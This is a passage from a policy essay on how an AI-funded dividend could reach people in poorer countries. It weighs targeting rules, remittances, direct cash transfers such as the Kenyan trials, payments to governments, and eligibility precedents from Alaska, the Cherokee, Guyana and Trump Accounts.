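The World Bank's economists are optimistic. Even in their worst-case estimates, potential growth in developing economies would exceed its average for the early 2020s. They argue mainly that a country with too few doctors, teachers and farming experts gains more from cheap expertise than a country that already has plenty. They cite AI weather forecasts that saved some small farmers in the Indian state of Telangana as much as $560, and a text-message tutoring system in Ghana that gave students almost an extra year of mathematics for as little as $5 each.

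If results like these spread, the farmer in Malawi could gain more from AI than from any dividend discussed so far. A good weather forecast seems worth much more than the $43 a year that Sanders's fund could pay everyone on Earth. The Center for Global Development's *New Industrial Revolution* likewise describes a future in which AI services become so widely available that inequality between countries falls. Björkegren is more doubtful about farms, since he thinks millions of data scientists wouldn't do much for smallholders whose problems need other solutions. But he expects very cheap AI could be worth using for tasks that never justified hiring a person, such as product design for a small workshop.

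Tadepalli (2026), in *Six takes on AI and global development*, accepts that countries can no longer grow by exporting call-center and back-office work, but thinks people overrated this path because it had worked for India and, to a lesser extent, the Philippines. He expects growth to come from imported machines, such as self-driving tractors and crop-spraying drones. In *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, Proenca (2026) also wants poorer countries to acquire such machines. On that view, money from abroad might do more good as investment in local firms than as checks to individuals.

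The optimistic case depends on benefits that have mostly not arrived. By April 2025, nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries had taken up ChatGPT, compared with 0.7 percent in low-income countries. The World Bank concedes that definitive evidence of faster growth or better jobs is hard to find. The UN Development Programme disagrees with the World Bank's outlook and warns of "a new era of rising inequality between countries" (quoted in *What will AI do to global inequality*).

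The World Bank and the International Labour Organization (ILO) studied 135 countries and concluded that in poorer ones, AI may cause disruption before it brings gains. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, their reason is that workers whose jobs AI can automate usually have internet access already, while many of those whom AI could help do not.

So AI may well leave most poor countries richer than they would have been without it and still ruin some people in them. That would weaken a claim by Malawi or the Philippines as a whole, but not the agent's, because a cheaper weather forecast in Telangana doesn't help her pay her rent.

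### What adjustment programs paid, and to whom

Governments have compensated people for losses from economic change before. The United States created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 for workers hurt by imports. At first, workers had to prove that imports were the major cause of their job loss and that a tariff cut had led to the imports, and officials didn't approve a single group for the first seven years. In 1974 Congress relaxed the test so that imports only had to have "contributed importantly" to the job loss, meaning that they had to be an important cause but not necessarily the most important one.

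A group of workers, their union or their employer could petition the Labor Department, which then investigated the workplace. If the department certified the group, each member could apply for retraining, extended income support and help with moving. Some workers over 50 who took a lower-paid job could receive half the difference in wages for two years, up to a total of $10,000. In the program's last full years, the department certified roughly 100,000 workers a year, and only a minority of them used the program.

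David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in 2013 that in places exposed to Chinese imports, federal disability payments rose more than 30 times as much as payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance. But the program did help the workers it reached. Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose petitions happened to go to lenient investigators with workers whose petitions went to strict ones, and found that approval raised earnings by about $50,000 over ten years. The Labor Department stopped certifying new groups of workers in July 2022, after Congress let the program lapse.

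When companies moved software work to India, the U.S. Labor Department at first denied Trade Adjustment Assistance to the American programmers who lost their jobs, on the grounds that software sent over the internet wasn't an "article". It reversed this policy in 2006 after losing in court. American programmers could then get help if their jobs moved to Bangalore, but no similar program covers a programmer in Bangalore who loses that job to AI.

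The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, which dates from 2007, pays part of the cost of retraining and job-search help after large rounds of layoffs. Governments apply for the money on behalf of workers, who can't apply themselves. The fund originally required about 1,000 layoffs but now requires 200. Since 2021, governments no longer have to prove that globalization caused the layoffs, so layoffs due to automation qualify. In roughly its first 16 years, the fund offered help to about 170,000 workers, or some 10,000 a year in a union of more than 400 million people. In 2024, EU governments cut its maximum yearly budget from €186 million to €30 million, in 2018 prices, partly because they had used so little of it.

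Both programs base eligibility on where the job was, so the nurse in Houston could have qualified for the American one without being a citizen. Neither helps workers abroad. Voters who pay for a program want to see results nearby, and the officials running it have no power to inspect a workplace in Manila.

There is at least one precedent for compensating for economic losses abroad. In 2006 the EU decided to cut its guaranteed sugar price by 36 percent. Eighteen former colonies and other poor countries, including Malawi, had been selling sugar at the guaranteed price under a trade agreement. The EU set aside about €1.2 billion over eight years to help them adjust. No one had to prove an individual loss, because it was clear which countries sold the sugar and which decision had lowered the price. Most of the money went through governments and public projects, so a cane cutter who lost his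 job had no right to any of it. The EU also had a treaty relationship with these countries, which AI companies do not have with the Philippines.

### Three rules for people abroad

A fund for people abroad could require each person to prove displacement, pay everyone who lost work in an affected occupation or region, or pay people based on poverty, whether or not AI affected them. An example with invented but plausible numbers helps compare these options. Suppose a country of 115 million people, about the size of the Philippines, has two million outsourcing workers. In one year 200,000 of them lose their jobs, 80,000 because of AI and 120,000 for other reasons. Another 20,000 people outside the industry, such as the cooks and van drivers who served the night shifts, also lose their living because of AI, which brings the total displaced by AI to 100,000.

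The table assumes that half of the outsourcing workers whom AI displaced can prove it, that none of the cooks and drivers can, and that officials wrongly accept 5 percent of the 120,000. It also assumes that 5,000 of the displaced are in the poorest fifth of the population and that officials identify that fifth perfectly.

| Rule | Displaced people paid | Displaced people missed | People paid whom AI didn't displace |
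|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of individual displacement | 40,000 | 60,000 | 6,000 |
| Loss of a job in the affected occupation | 80,000 | 20,000 | 120,000 |
| Membership of the poorest fifth | 5,000 | 95,000 | About 23 million |

Requiring each worker to prove that AI displaced them wastes the least money on people without a claim, but it misses most of those who have one. It favors people with contracts, payslips and a former employer willing to name AI as the cause of the job loss. A freelancer in Lahore whose clients stopped writing to her has none of these. Poor countries would find this approach especially hard to run. The World Bank notes that large informal sectors and weak tax administration already make it difficult for them to identify vulnerable people.

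Paying by occupation removes the need to prove what caused each loss. The 120,000 people it pays wrongly have at least lost their jobs, so the mistake is fairly benign. Officials still have to decide which occupations count, and they can use the kind of comparison Liu and colleagues made. They also have to keep requiring that a person lost work, since otherwise the payments would also go to 1.8 million people who still have their jobs. A regional version would pay residents of a hard-hit district, including the cooks and drivers but also surgeons and landlords who lost nothing.

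A poverty test is a bad way to identify displaced workers, because call-center agents earn more than most Filipinos. In 2023 the official poverty line for a family of five was about 13,900 pesos a month, roughly $250. If an agent's husband earns more than that, she can lose her whole income without her family counting as poor. Including the 23 million people in the last column is a mistake only if the purpose is to compensate for displacement. They should come before the agent if the purpose is to meet need.

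Poverty tests also make mistakes. Caitlin Brown, Martin Ravallion and Dominique van de Walle tested common ways of identifying poor households on data from nine African countries. The methods excluded many poor people, and a simple payment to everyone reduced poverty about as much as targeting with these methods did. Better data helps somewhat. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash, used mobile-phone records to choose recipients in Togo during the pandemic, and *AI and the future of development* reports that this cut wrongful exclusion by 8 to 14 percent.

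If Sanders's fund set aside 1 percent of its yearly payout for people abroad, that would come to $3.5 billion a year. Divided among the 200,000 people in the example who lost outsourcing jobs, it would give each of them $17,500, nearly three years of the agent's pay, compared with about $2 each if it were divided among the poorest fifth of humanity. Even if ten countries had losses on that scale, the occupational rule could pay each displaced worker $1,750.

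For a fund meant to compensate for displacement, the occupational rule looks best. It could start with call-center work, routine back-office work and freelance writing, cover workers for a year or two after each job loss, and drop an occupation when the evidence of damage fades. The agent would qualify, but not the farmer. However, the evidence that poor people can make good use of money is much stronger than the evidence that AI has displaced many workers abroad, so a drafter with a large sum to give away should probably base payments on poverty and say openly that need is the reason. If the farmer were paid as a victim of AI, her payment would depend on a loss that nobody has measured, and AI may turn out to benefit her.

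## Getting money to people in other countries

The farmer in Malawi would have high priority for any payment based on poverty, but no American agency has a record of her or a way to pay her. A rich country could send money from an AI fund abroad by paying its migrants and relying on them to send some of it home, by paying foreign governments, or by paying individuals abroad directly. Politicians may be tempted to pay migrants, because that needs no new institution and no vote for foreign aid.

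### Who receives money from migrants now

Migrants already send home much more money than the AI funds now under discussion could pay out. These remittances totaled $856 billion worldwide in 2024, according to the World Bank's *Cutting the cost of sending money home*. Low- and middle-income countries received $653 billion of that, nearly twice what Sanders's fund would pay out in a year.

The International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency, gives a newer figure of $728.6 billion for 2025, according to Global Issues' *Money sent home by migrants nearly doubles in a decade* (2026). That is more than four times all official development aid. The two agencies may count differently, so the gap between their totals isn't a good measure of a year's growth.

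Much of the money sent as remittances goes to large middle-income countries. India received $138 billion in 2024 and Mexico $68 billion, according to the World Bank's *Tracking the changing role of foreign direct investment and remittances*. The countries eligible to borrow from the Bank's arm for the poorest countries received $189 billion in total. That is more than $500 per person in Mexico and roughly $100 per person in those countries.

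IFAD estimates that 220 million people send remittances to about 1.1 billion relatives. Low- and middle-income countries have about 6.7 billion people, so roughly five in six of them receive no remittances. Recipients are seldom the very poorest, because sending a relative abroad means paying for visas, flights or smugglers. Families spend about three quarters of the money on immediate needs such as food and shelter. Dinarte, Jaume and colleagues (2021), in *Not by Land nor by Sea*, note that most household studies link remittances to less poverty and better health, though studies of whole economies disagree about their effect on growth.

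Sending money abroad costs an average of 6.36 percent of the amount sent, according to the World Bank's *Remittance Prices Worldwide*, a database covering 367 pairs of countries. Digital transfers cost around 4 percent and cash transfers around 7 percent. The World Bank reports the highest average costs for sub-Saharan Africa. Identity checks often limit migrants without papers to cash, so the people with the least money tend to pay the highest rates.

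### How migrants respond to income and to hardship at home

Migrants send more money home when they have more. The Asian financial crisis of 1997 suddenly changed how much the wages of Filipino workers in dozens of countries were worth in pesos. The economist Dean Yang found that when a worker's currency gained 10 percent against the peso, remittances to the family rose by about 6 percent.

Job losses among migrants reduce remittances, often with a delay. Employment among Latin American immigrants in the United States fell by about 5 percent in 2008, but remittances to Mexico, Central America and the Dominican Republic dropped by only 2 percent that year and then by 17 percent in 2009. The New York Fed's *Has the Pandemic Reduced U.S. Remittances Going to Latin America?* (2020) suggests that migrants draw on their savings first.

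Remittances also respond to trouble at home. Yang and HwaJung Choi found in 2007 that when bad rainfall cut the income of Philippine households with a member overseas, remittances replaced about 60 percent of the loss. *Defying the odds*, from the French development research foundation FERDI, reports that migrants sent more in 2020 as infections rose in their home countries. Dinarte and colleagues found no such pattern across Mexican municipalities that year, so the response may be weaker than it looks in national figures. Either way, a family needs someone abroad to benefit, so a farmer in Malawi with no relative overseas would receive no remittances if the rains failed.

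Unlike wages, a dividend would be public knowledge. Kate Ambler ran an experiment with Salvadoran migrants around Washington, D.C., who decided how to split a possible cash prize between themselves and a relative at home. They gave less when the relative wouldn't learn of their choice. If newspapers in Manila report that every US resident is getting $1,000, the nurse in Houston will have trouble hiding it, and she may send home a larger share of it than of her overtime pay.

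### Did the 2020 stimulus checks reach Mexico?

The closest thing to a trial of whether a dividend would reach people abroad came in spring 2020, when the US government sent most adults $1,200. Forecasters expected remittances to developing countries to fall by 20 percent that year, partly because migrants worked in the industries that closed; the Federal Reserve (2020) pointed to restaurants, hotels, construction and household cleaning. Recorded remittances to Mexico instead rose by more than 11 percent.

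The New York Fed attributed part of the rise in remittances to relief payments. It estimated that about half of US residents born in Mexico, Central America and the Dominican Republic qualified, and that they received roughly $24 billion between April and September, including extra unemployment benefits as well as checks. That is enough money to make the explanation plausible. If they had sent home 15 percent, that would be $3.6 billion, compared with a rise of a little over $4 billion in recorded remittances to Mexico. But the estimate shows only that the migrants had the money, and the New York Fed acknowledged that it couldn't observe what they would have sent without it.

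Dinarte and colleagues think much of the recorded rise in remittances was money that had previously gone uncounted. Before the pandemic, many people carried cash across the border, and official statistics missed most of it. When travel stopped, they had to use wire transfers, which the statistics include. If this is right, recorded remittances should have risen most in towns near the border, and they did. During the pandemic, a 10 percent longer trip to the nearest crossing was associated with 0.39 percent less in remittances. A later version by Dinarte Diaz, Jaume and colleagues, *Neither by Land nor by Sea*, found larger increases in municipalities that had relied more on informal channels.

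They also tested the effect of the relief law directly and found that towns whose emigrants lived in states with more generous unemployment benefits didn't receive noticeably more. Recorded remittances also rose in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Kosovo, which have few emigrants in the United States. And in World Bank phone surveys, households in developing countries reported a large fall in the remittances they received, which is hard to reconcile with a real boom.

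The study compares Mexican towns with each other, so it would miss any boost that the law gave to all of them equally. The checks may well have kept remittances from falling further, but the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that giving money to US residents visibly raised the total reaching Mexico.

### Taxes on money sent abroad

Since January 1, 2026, the United States has taxed some remittances at 1 percent. The tax applies when the sender pays with cash, a money order, a cashier's check or something similar, according to the IRS (2026). The sender owes the tax, and the transfer company collects it. Transfers from bank accounts and US debit or credit cards are exempt. An early version of the bill would have charged 5 percent, but only to non-citizens.

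Before the tax began, the Center for Global Development's *Even at 1 Percent, the US Remittance Tax Hits Poor Countries Hard* forecast that Mexico would lose over $1.5 billion a year. The forecast assumed that each 1 percent rise in cost reduces the amount people send by about 1.6 percent, and that the exemptions would have little effect.

So far the forecast looks too pessimistic. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Remittances to Latin America and the Caribbean Ease After 2025 Surge* (2026) found no sign that the tax had a significant effect. Remittances to the region were 5.7 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. One reason is that the tax is easy to avoid. In a February survey of 200 migrants, reported in the Inter-American Dialogue's *Change and Continuity in Money Transfers in 2026* (2026), only 40 percent had paid the tax on their last transfer, and two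 fifths of those planned to switch to another method. But the dollar also weakened over the same period, so migrants had to send more dollars to buy the same groceries in Mexico, and this could be hiding some damage from the tax.

States are adding their own charges. Pizzolato (2026) reports in *Tennessee remittance tax adds to Trump's immigration crackdown* that Tennessee's law sets a $10 fee on transfers under $500, with a further 2 percent above that. Someone there who sent $150 of a dividend home in cash could pay $10 to the state, $1.50 to the federal government and about $10.50 to the transfer company, a total of almost 15 percent. A country that wanted its migrants to share the benefits of AI with people abroad would at least have to stop taxing these transfers.

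### How much of a dividend would leave the country

Suppose Congress pays $1,000 a year to 25 million non-citizen residents, a round number slightly above current estimates, and they send 15 percent of it home. The total is:

25 million × $1,000 × 0.15 = $3.75 billion

Divided among 6.7 billion people in low- and middle-income countries, that is 56 cents each, or 52 cents after average transfer costs.

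The 15 percent is the Inter-American Dialogue's figure for the share of income that migrants used to send to Latin America, which rose to 18 percent in 2025. The figure covers only people who send money, and many of the 25 million are children or send nothing, so applying it to everyone's dividend probably overestimates how much would be sent. The table shows how much the result depends on this percentage.

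| Share sent home | Total per year | Per person in low- and middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $1.25 billion | $0.19 |
| 15 percent | $3.75 billion | $0.56 |
| 18 percent | $4.5 billion | $0.67 |
| 30 percent | $7.5 billion | $1.12 |
| 50 percent | $12.5 billion | $1.87 |
| 100 percent | $25 billion | $3.73 |

Even if every non-citizen gave away the entire check, the average person in a poorer country would receive less than $4.

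Nobody would receive the average. About seven million Mexican citizens live in the United States, and at $150 each they would send around $1 billion, or $8 for every person in Mexico. If 5,000 Malawians live in the United States, which is only a guess at the scale, they would send $750,000, or about 3 cents for every person in Malawi. The call-center agent in Manila might do well if the nurse in Houston were her cousin. This route sends money to places with many emigrants, and the number of emigrants from a place has little to do with how poor it is or how much AI harms it.

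The rule on legal status would cut the sum further. Perhaps 14 million people live in the United States without full legal permission. If the dividend left them all out, the remaining 11 million would send $1.65 billion, or 25 cents per person. Those excluded also have especially close ties to families abroad. The Inter-American Dialogue estimates that irregular migrants made up 80 percent of recent migration from Central America and that most began sending money in the year they arrived. The roofer in Atlanta probably supports a village in Honduras more reliably than most green-card holders do, yet drafters are most likely to exclude people like him.

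Immigration policy affects remittances more than the dividend does. IFAD's figures imply that the average sender sends home about $3,300 a year. At that rate, 1.1 million additional migrant workers would send home as much as all 25 million non-citizens would from their dividends. The Inter-American Dialogue expects the United States to lose about 750,000 senders in 2026 through deportations and lower migration. Howard worried that including non-citizens in the dividend could lead voters to admit fewer of them. Even a slight reduction could leave people in poor countries with less money.

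Paying non-citizen residents may be right for other reasons, and the money they send home is welcome, but it is a very poor substitute for including people abroad. Pedro de Vasconcellos, who manages IFAD's work on remittances, similarly says that this is private family money and "cannot substitute" for public investment or social protection. The nurse has her own rent to pay, and whatever she sends home comes out of her share rather than from the fund.

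### If AI takes migrants' jobs

Remittances depend on migrants having work, so they could shrink when people abroad need them most. Yelizarova lists countries that rely on remittances among those that would struggle to adapt if AI replaced much human labor.

There is little direct evidence so far that AI is reducing the number of migrants who send money home. The Mexican-born workforce in the United States was about 730,000 smaller in early 2026 than a year before, according to the IDB, but the number of workers from the rest of Latin America and the Caribbean grew by 360,000. AI is unlikely to explain that pattern, and the Inter-American Dialogue attributes the drop in senders mostly to deportations and lower migration. Many Latin American migrants build houses, pick fruit or clean hotels, and software alone can't yet do those jobs.

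India may be more exposed. A survey by its central bank found that the United States supplied about 28 percent of the country's remittances in 2023–24, and many Indians there work in software. If American firms hired fewer foreign programmers because AI wrote the code, families in India would lose income even though no one in India had lost a job.

### Two large cash trials in Kenya

People can receive direct payments without having a relative overseas. Two of the largest trials of such payments took place in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly sent money to people's mobile phones.

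Dennis Egger, Johannes Haushofer, Edward Miguel, Paul Niehaus and Michael Walker studied how a large influx of cash affects a local economy. Their trial covered 653 villages in Siaya County, in western Kenya. In randomly chosen villages, more than 10,500 poor households, identified by their thatched roofs, received about $1,000 each, roughly three quarters of a household's annual spending. In some areas two thirds of the villages got the money and in others one third, so the researchers could measure effects on neighbors as well as recipients.

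At their peak, the transfers equaled more than 15 percent of the local economy. A year and a half later, recipients spent more and owned more. Households that got nothing also spent more, by about 13 percent, mainly because they earned more from work as recipients bought things nearby. Prices rose by only about 0.1 percent. The researchers estimated that each dollar of transfers raised local output by about $2.50, but this estimate is rough and the true figure could be much lower.

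A 2025 follow-up study of births in the same area found that deaths before a child's first birthday had fallen by nearly half in households that received the money. The effect was greater for families who lived near good medical care.

The second trial, by Abhijit Banerjee, Tavneet Suri and colleagues, tested something closer to a UBI. It covered 295 villages, and in most of them every adult was eligible:

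- In 44 villages, adults get about 75 cents a day, paid monthly, for twelve years.
- In 80 villages, they got the same monthly amount for two years.
- In 71 villages, they got roughly the two-year total, about $500, as a lump sum.
- In 100 villages, nobody got anything, for comparison.

After about two years, people in the lump-sum and twelve-year villages had started more businesses than people on the two-year plan. By then, adults on the twelve-year plan had received no more than those on the two-year plan, so the promise of future money seems to have changed how they used the money they already had. Many joined savings clubs whose members take turns collecting the pot, which converts small monthly payments into an occasional large one. Total work didn't fall, although some people left their employers to work for themselves. During the first months of the pandemic, recipients were 5 to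 11 percentage points less likely to report going hungry.

These are strong trials by the standards of social science, with random assignment and thousands of households, but there are reasons for caution. Niehaus co-founded GiveDirectly and co-wrote both studies. Kenya has unusually good mobile payments, and the twelve-year transfers haven't finished. The low inflation may depend on scale, because shops in Siaya could restock from the rest of Kenya. If every village in Malawi received cash at once, much of the extra supply would have to come from abroad, over bad roads.

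At 75 cents a day, an adult gets $274 a year, about six times the $43 that Sanders's fund could give each person if it paid everyone on Earth equally. Neither trial shows that payments of $43 would lead to many new businesses.

### Paying governments or paying people

A foreign government can pay for roads, vaccination campaigns and district hospitals, which the farmer couldn't buy with a payment that covers a goat or a metal roof. Her government also has some idea of who lives where, and it will still be there when a charity's grant runs out.

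The main objection is that the money may not reach the people it is meant for. In the early 1990s, Uganda's government sent grants to primary schools, and Ritva Reinikka and Jakob Svensson found that the schools received only 13 percent of the money on average. Local officials kept most of the rest. The share rose to about 80 percent after the government began publishing the amounts in newspapers, though other reforms probably helped.

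Some aid money leaves the country it was meant for. Jørgen Juel Andersen, Niels Johannesen and Bob Rijkers studied 22 countries that depend heavily on aid and found that when the World Bank paid out money, deposits from those countries in offshore tax havens rose by an amount equal to about 7.5 percent of the aid. That loss is bad, but it is about the same share that a migrant pays in fees to send money home.

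In 2013 investigators discovered that officials and businesspeople in Malawi had stolen about $32 million from the treasury within six months, in what became known as the Cashgate scandal. Donors stopped paying into the national budget, and people who had no part in the theft lost services. If an AI fund paid $3.5 billion a year to Malawi alone, the payments would nearly equal the government's whole budget, and few treasuries anywhere could absorb a sum that large relative to their budgets without trouble.

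When people are paid directly, fewer others handle the money, but it can still be stolen. In 2022 and 2023, GiveDirectly lost about $900,000 in the Democratic Republic of Congo when some of its staff diverted payments meant for roughly 1,700 families. The charity had let staff register SIM cards for recipients because the area was too dangerous for the usual arrangements. Payments are hardest to protect in dangerous areas like this, where people also need them badly.

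Objections based on sovereignty are harder to deal with than theft. In 2017 the Philippine government under Rodrigo Duterte rejected new European Union grants because it regarded their conditions as interference, and the EU's ambassador estimated the loss at about €250 million. A government can also block direct payments by refusing a permit or pressuring phone companies. Some of its reasons may be good. A foreign fund that chose which districts to pay, and paid more than the state's own pension, would have a lot of power over a country without answering to anyone in it.

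A fund can combine paying people directly with working through their governments. Malawi already runs a cash program for its poorest households, largely with donors' money, and an outside fund could add to those payments and audit a sample of recipients by phone. The fund would use the government's lists, but its money would stay out of the general budget. A dividend is supposed to belong to individuals, so paying people should be the starting point. Grants to governments make more sense for clinics and roads, and a fund could reserve part of its money for such grants, provided it stopped describing that part as a payment to each person.

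### Starting with the poorest places

A global fund could begin in the poorest districts, where each dollar helps most, and expand to other places as its income grows. Yelizarova favors this order partly because a small early version would build the systems and trust needed for a larger one.

A fund with $3.5 billion a year, equal to 5 percent of Anthropic's fund at its offer price or 1 percent of the Sanders payout, would have about $3 billion left if delivery cost 15 percent. At the Kenyan rate of $274 a year, it could pay 10.9 million adults, almost exactly the adult population of Malawi, leaving nothing for other countries such as Mozambique.

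The fund could instead give each household $1,000 once and move on. It would reach about three million households a year and cover Malawi in less than two years. Around 800 million people live in extreme poverty, or 160 million households of five, so reaching all of them would take more than fifty years, or a little over five with $35 billion a year. Lump sums did about as well as long-term payments in the early Kenyan results, which is a point in this option's favor. But dividends are usually paid repeatedly, and a child born in a district the year after the fund left would get nothing.

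Whichever version it chose, the fund would need to publish in advance the order in which places would join and what would trigger each expansion. Otherwise every government would lobby to go next. The fund should also fix the payment per person and expand only when its income rises, so that the first recipients have no reason to oppose adding new districts.

Paying everyone in a poor district avoids the errors of testing each household's income, but it also pays a few shopkeepers who don't need the money and misses poor people who live in richer districts. People might also move in to collect. A cutoff date for residence, set before the announcement, would prevent most of this in the first round, but not in later rounds, once everybody knew which district was next.

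Cash is safer than shares. Yelizarova recalls that Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state companies after the Soviet Union collapsed. Most people had little idea what the vouchers were worth and needed money, so they sold them cheaply to brokers, and a few buyers became very rich. A similar scheme went better in Czechoslovakia, where the economy was calmer and a long public campaign had explained it. If someone sent the farmer stock in an American AI company, she, like the Russians, would need money and have little idea what the stock was worth.

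### Why earlier global funds went short of money

Rich countries have promised money to the rest of the world many times. In 1970 the UN General Assembly set a target for them to give 0.7 percent of national income in aid. Only Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark met it in 2024. In 2022 governments agreed to create a fund for countries damaged by climate change. By mid-2025 they had pledged less than $800 million, while estimates of the need ran to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The United States had also given up its seat on the fund's board by then.

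Funds that depend on future profits have done no better. The 1982 Law of the Sea treaty declared the minerals of the deep seabed the "common heritage of mankind" and provided for sharing the proceeds. More than forty years later, no commercial mine had opened under it, so there were no proceeds to share. The United States never joined the treaty. Wiaterek and Snoeij describe a similar disappointment over outer space, which the UN wanted countries to explore for everyone's benefit.

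Most of the people who would receive money from these funds can't vote in the countries that would pay for them, so a finance minister with a tight budget loses little by cutting a payment to Malawi. Each paying country can also hope that others will pay instead. Wiaterek and Snoeij, who point out that governments treat AI as a matter of national security, expect the United States and China to use any sharing to win allies, much as they have used aid. The Philippines might then get a generous offer because of where its ports are, while Malawi might get none.

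A levy that doesn't need annual renewal has a better record. In 2006 France began adding a small charge to airline tickets and sent much of the money to Unitaid, an agency that buys medicines for HIV, malaria and tuberculosis in poorer countries. Several other countries joined. The charge was only a few euros on most tickets, and passengers paid it with little protest. It raised money every year, though far less than a global dividend would need.

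Shares could work the same way. Yelizarova doubts that a windfall clause would work as first written, because companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits to stay under the threshold. She thinks an ownership stake is harder to evade. A fund that already held shares, as Anthropic's does, wouldn't need a parliament to approve the farmer's payments each year, but it would need rules to stop later managers from spending the money in their own country instead.

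## Writing the rules on births, departures and proof of identity

Suppose a global fund picks the farmer's district in Malawi and pays everyone who lives there on a set date. Her daughter is born a week later, her brother leaves for a job in South Africa, and her cousin has lost his identity card. The fund still needs more detailed rules to decide whether these three qualify. In some real schemes, rules like these have excluded most of the people who had been promised payment.

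### Children born after the list closes

In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska's Native peoples. The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act gave about 44 million acres and $962.5 million to new Native-owned corporations, including twelve regional ones and some 200 in villages. Shareholders had to be US citizens with at least one quarter Alaska Native ancestry and be alive on December 18, 1971, the day the act became law. Roughly 80,000 people enrolled, and most received 100 shares in a regional corporation.

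A girl born on December 19 got no shares. She could inherit some, but inheritance spreads shares unevenly. If two parents left their 200 regional shares to five children, each would get 40, while an only child would get all 200. Most Alaska Native people alive today were born too late to receive original shares.

A fixed date keeps the number of shares the same, and nobody has to track births. It would also make sense if the act had compensated individuals for something they personally gave up that day, but the land had belonged to whole peoples for thousands of years, and children born later lost it too.

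Congress amended the act in 1988 so that a corporation's shareholders could vote to issue shares to people born after the date. New shares dilute old ones, so shareholders had to accept smaller dividends to include other people's children as well as their own. At least six of the twelve regional corporations have issued such shares. Arctic Slope Regional Corporation, in the oil-rich far north, grew from about 3,700 shareholders to more than 13,000. Some corporations issued new shares that expire when the holder dies. Where shareholders haven't approved new shares, a person's stake still depends on their birth date and their relatives.

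The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, in North Carolina, includes children no matter when they are born. To qualify, a newborn needs an ancestor on a 1924 tribal roll and at least one-sixteenth Eastern Cherokee ancestry. The tribe divides part of its casino profits among its members, who receive between $3,000 and $6,000 twice a year, according to Yelizarova. It holds children's shares in trust until they are adults and often requires them to take a money-management course before they are paid. At $9,000 a year, a child would have $162,000 at 18, before taxes and investment returns. The tribe now releases the money in stages up to age 25.

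A trust protects a child's money from a parent who would waste it, but it doesn't help a six-year-old who is hungry now. Randall Akee and colleagues studied Cherokee children after the tribe began paying their parents. In the poorest families, an extra $4,000 a year for the household was associated with about one more year of schooling by age 21. The estimate is uncertain because the study followed only about 1,400 children, most of them non-Native neighbors in the comparison group. Still, it supports paying poor parents at least part of a child's share immediately, and the farmer's household would probably benefit more from cash than from a trust. For the newborn in Ohio, half of each payment could be saved.

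### Removing people who are already on the list

Federal law lets tribes pay casino profits to individual members if the Interior Department approves the plan. Tribes decide who their members are. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the Supreme Court left membership disputes almost entirely to the tribes, so people whom a tribe removes usually can't get help from a federal court.

The case that casino payments cause removals looks strongest at Pechanga, a band in southern California with a very profitable casino. In 2004 its enrollment committee removed about 130 of roughly 1,000 adult members, saying their shared ancestor had left the community. Each lost more than $100,000 a year. If the band kept paying out the same total, each remaining member's payment rose by about 15 percent. The committee removed a second family in 2006, although an anthropologist the band had hired concluded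 that the family's ancestor did belong.

In *Dismembered* (2017), David Wilkins and Shelly Hulse Wilkins counted almost 80 tribes that had removed members. Many removals came after tribal casinos spread in the 1990s, which fits the idea that money was the motive. But more than 100 tribes make per-person payments, and most haven't expelled whole families. The Nooksack, in Washington state, also began expelling about 300 people in 2013 even though members received almost nothing from the tribe's casinos. Tribal leaders said these families, many of them part Filipino, lacked the required ancestor. The families accused the chairman of getting rid of voters who opposed him.

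Family rivalries, fights for control of the tribal council and real mistakes in old records can all lead a tribe to remove members. A casino can make each of these worse even if nobody is greedy. It attracts new applicants for membership, which gives the tribe a reason to check its rolls, and it makes a council seat more valuable. Nobody seems to have compared tribes carefully enough to separate these causes. The evidence shows that large payments raise the stakes of a membership dispute, but not that they usually start one.

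A small group sharing a rich fund would need stronger protection against removals than a national AI dividend would, because each removal could noticeably raise the remaining members' payments. The Confederated Tribes of Grand Ronde, in Oregon, removed 86 people in 2014, and the tribe's own appeals court restored them two years later, partly because the tribe had waited almost thirty years to question their enrollment. To prevent such late challenges, a drafter could give officials only a few years to contest a person's place on the list. The rules could also let people collect payments while they appeal.

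### Citizens who leave

In October 2024, Guyana, which has earned large sums from oil since 2019, announced a cash grant of 200,000 Guyanese dollars (about $960) for each household. A widow living alone would have received as much as a couple with three grown children, and officials would have had to decide who belonged to which household. The government soon switched to 100,000 Guyanese dollars for each citizen aged 18 or over.

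Citizens living abroad could claim the grant too if they had a valid Guyanese passport or identity card, but they had to be in Guyana to register. Hundreds of thousands of Guyanese live in New York, Toronto and other foreign cities, and for many of them the flight would cost more than the grant. The rule mainly helped emigrants who were going home anyway.

This spared the government from sending money abroad or telling citizens who had emigrated that they no longer counted. But it favors people who can afford to travel. Under the same rule, the teacher in Portugal could collect an American AI dividend if she spent Christmas in Ohio, but would lose it if she stayed in Portugal to look after a sick child. If Congress wants to pay citizens wherever they live, a consulate can check her passport for much less than the price of a flight. If it wants to pay only residents, it should say so and list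 the absences it will excuse, as Alaska does.

A rule also has to cover people who move during the year. If eligibility depends only on where someone lives on December 31, a person who emigrates on December 30 gets nothing, while one who leaves two days later gets a full year's payment. Paying by the month would avoid this, though officials would need to know when people left.

### From "every kid in America" to active Trump Accounts

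The 2025 tax law gave $1,000 to newborn citizens through Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children. Older children can have one too. According to the IRS's *Trump Accounts* page, a child must have a valid Social Security number and be under 18 at the end of the year in which the account opens. A child with a green card can therefore have an account, but the $1,000 is limited to citizens, and an adult has to request it separately.

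When Trump Accounts launched in July 2026, parents had to sign their children up. By late September, about 7 million of the 73 million eligible children had joined (Rubin and Ebeling, *Treasury Will Auto-Enroll 60 Million Children in Trump Accounts*, Wall Street Journal, 2026). The Treasury then opened accounts for over 60 million more children without waiting for their parents to sign them up. But an adult still has to claim each account by proving their own identity and their relationship to the child (*Treasury Completes Automatic Enrollment for Trump Accounts*, 2026).

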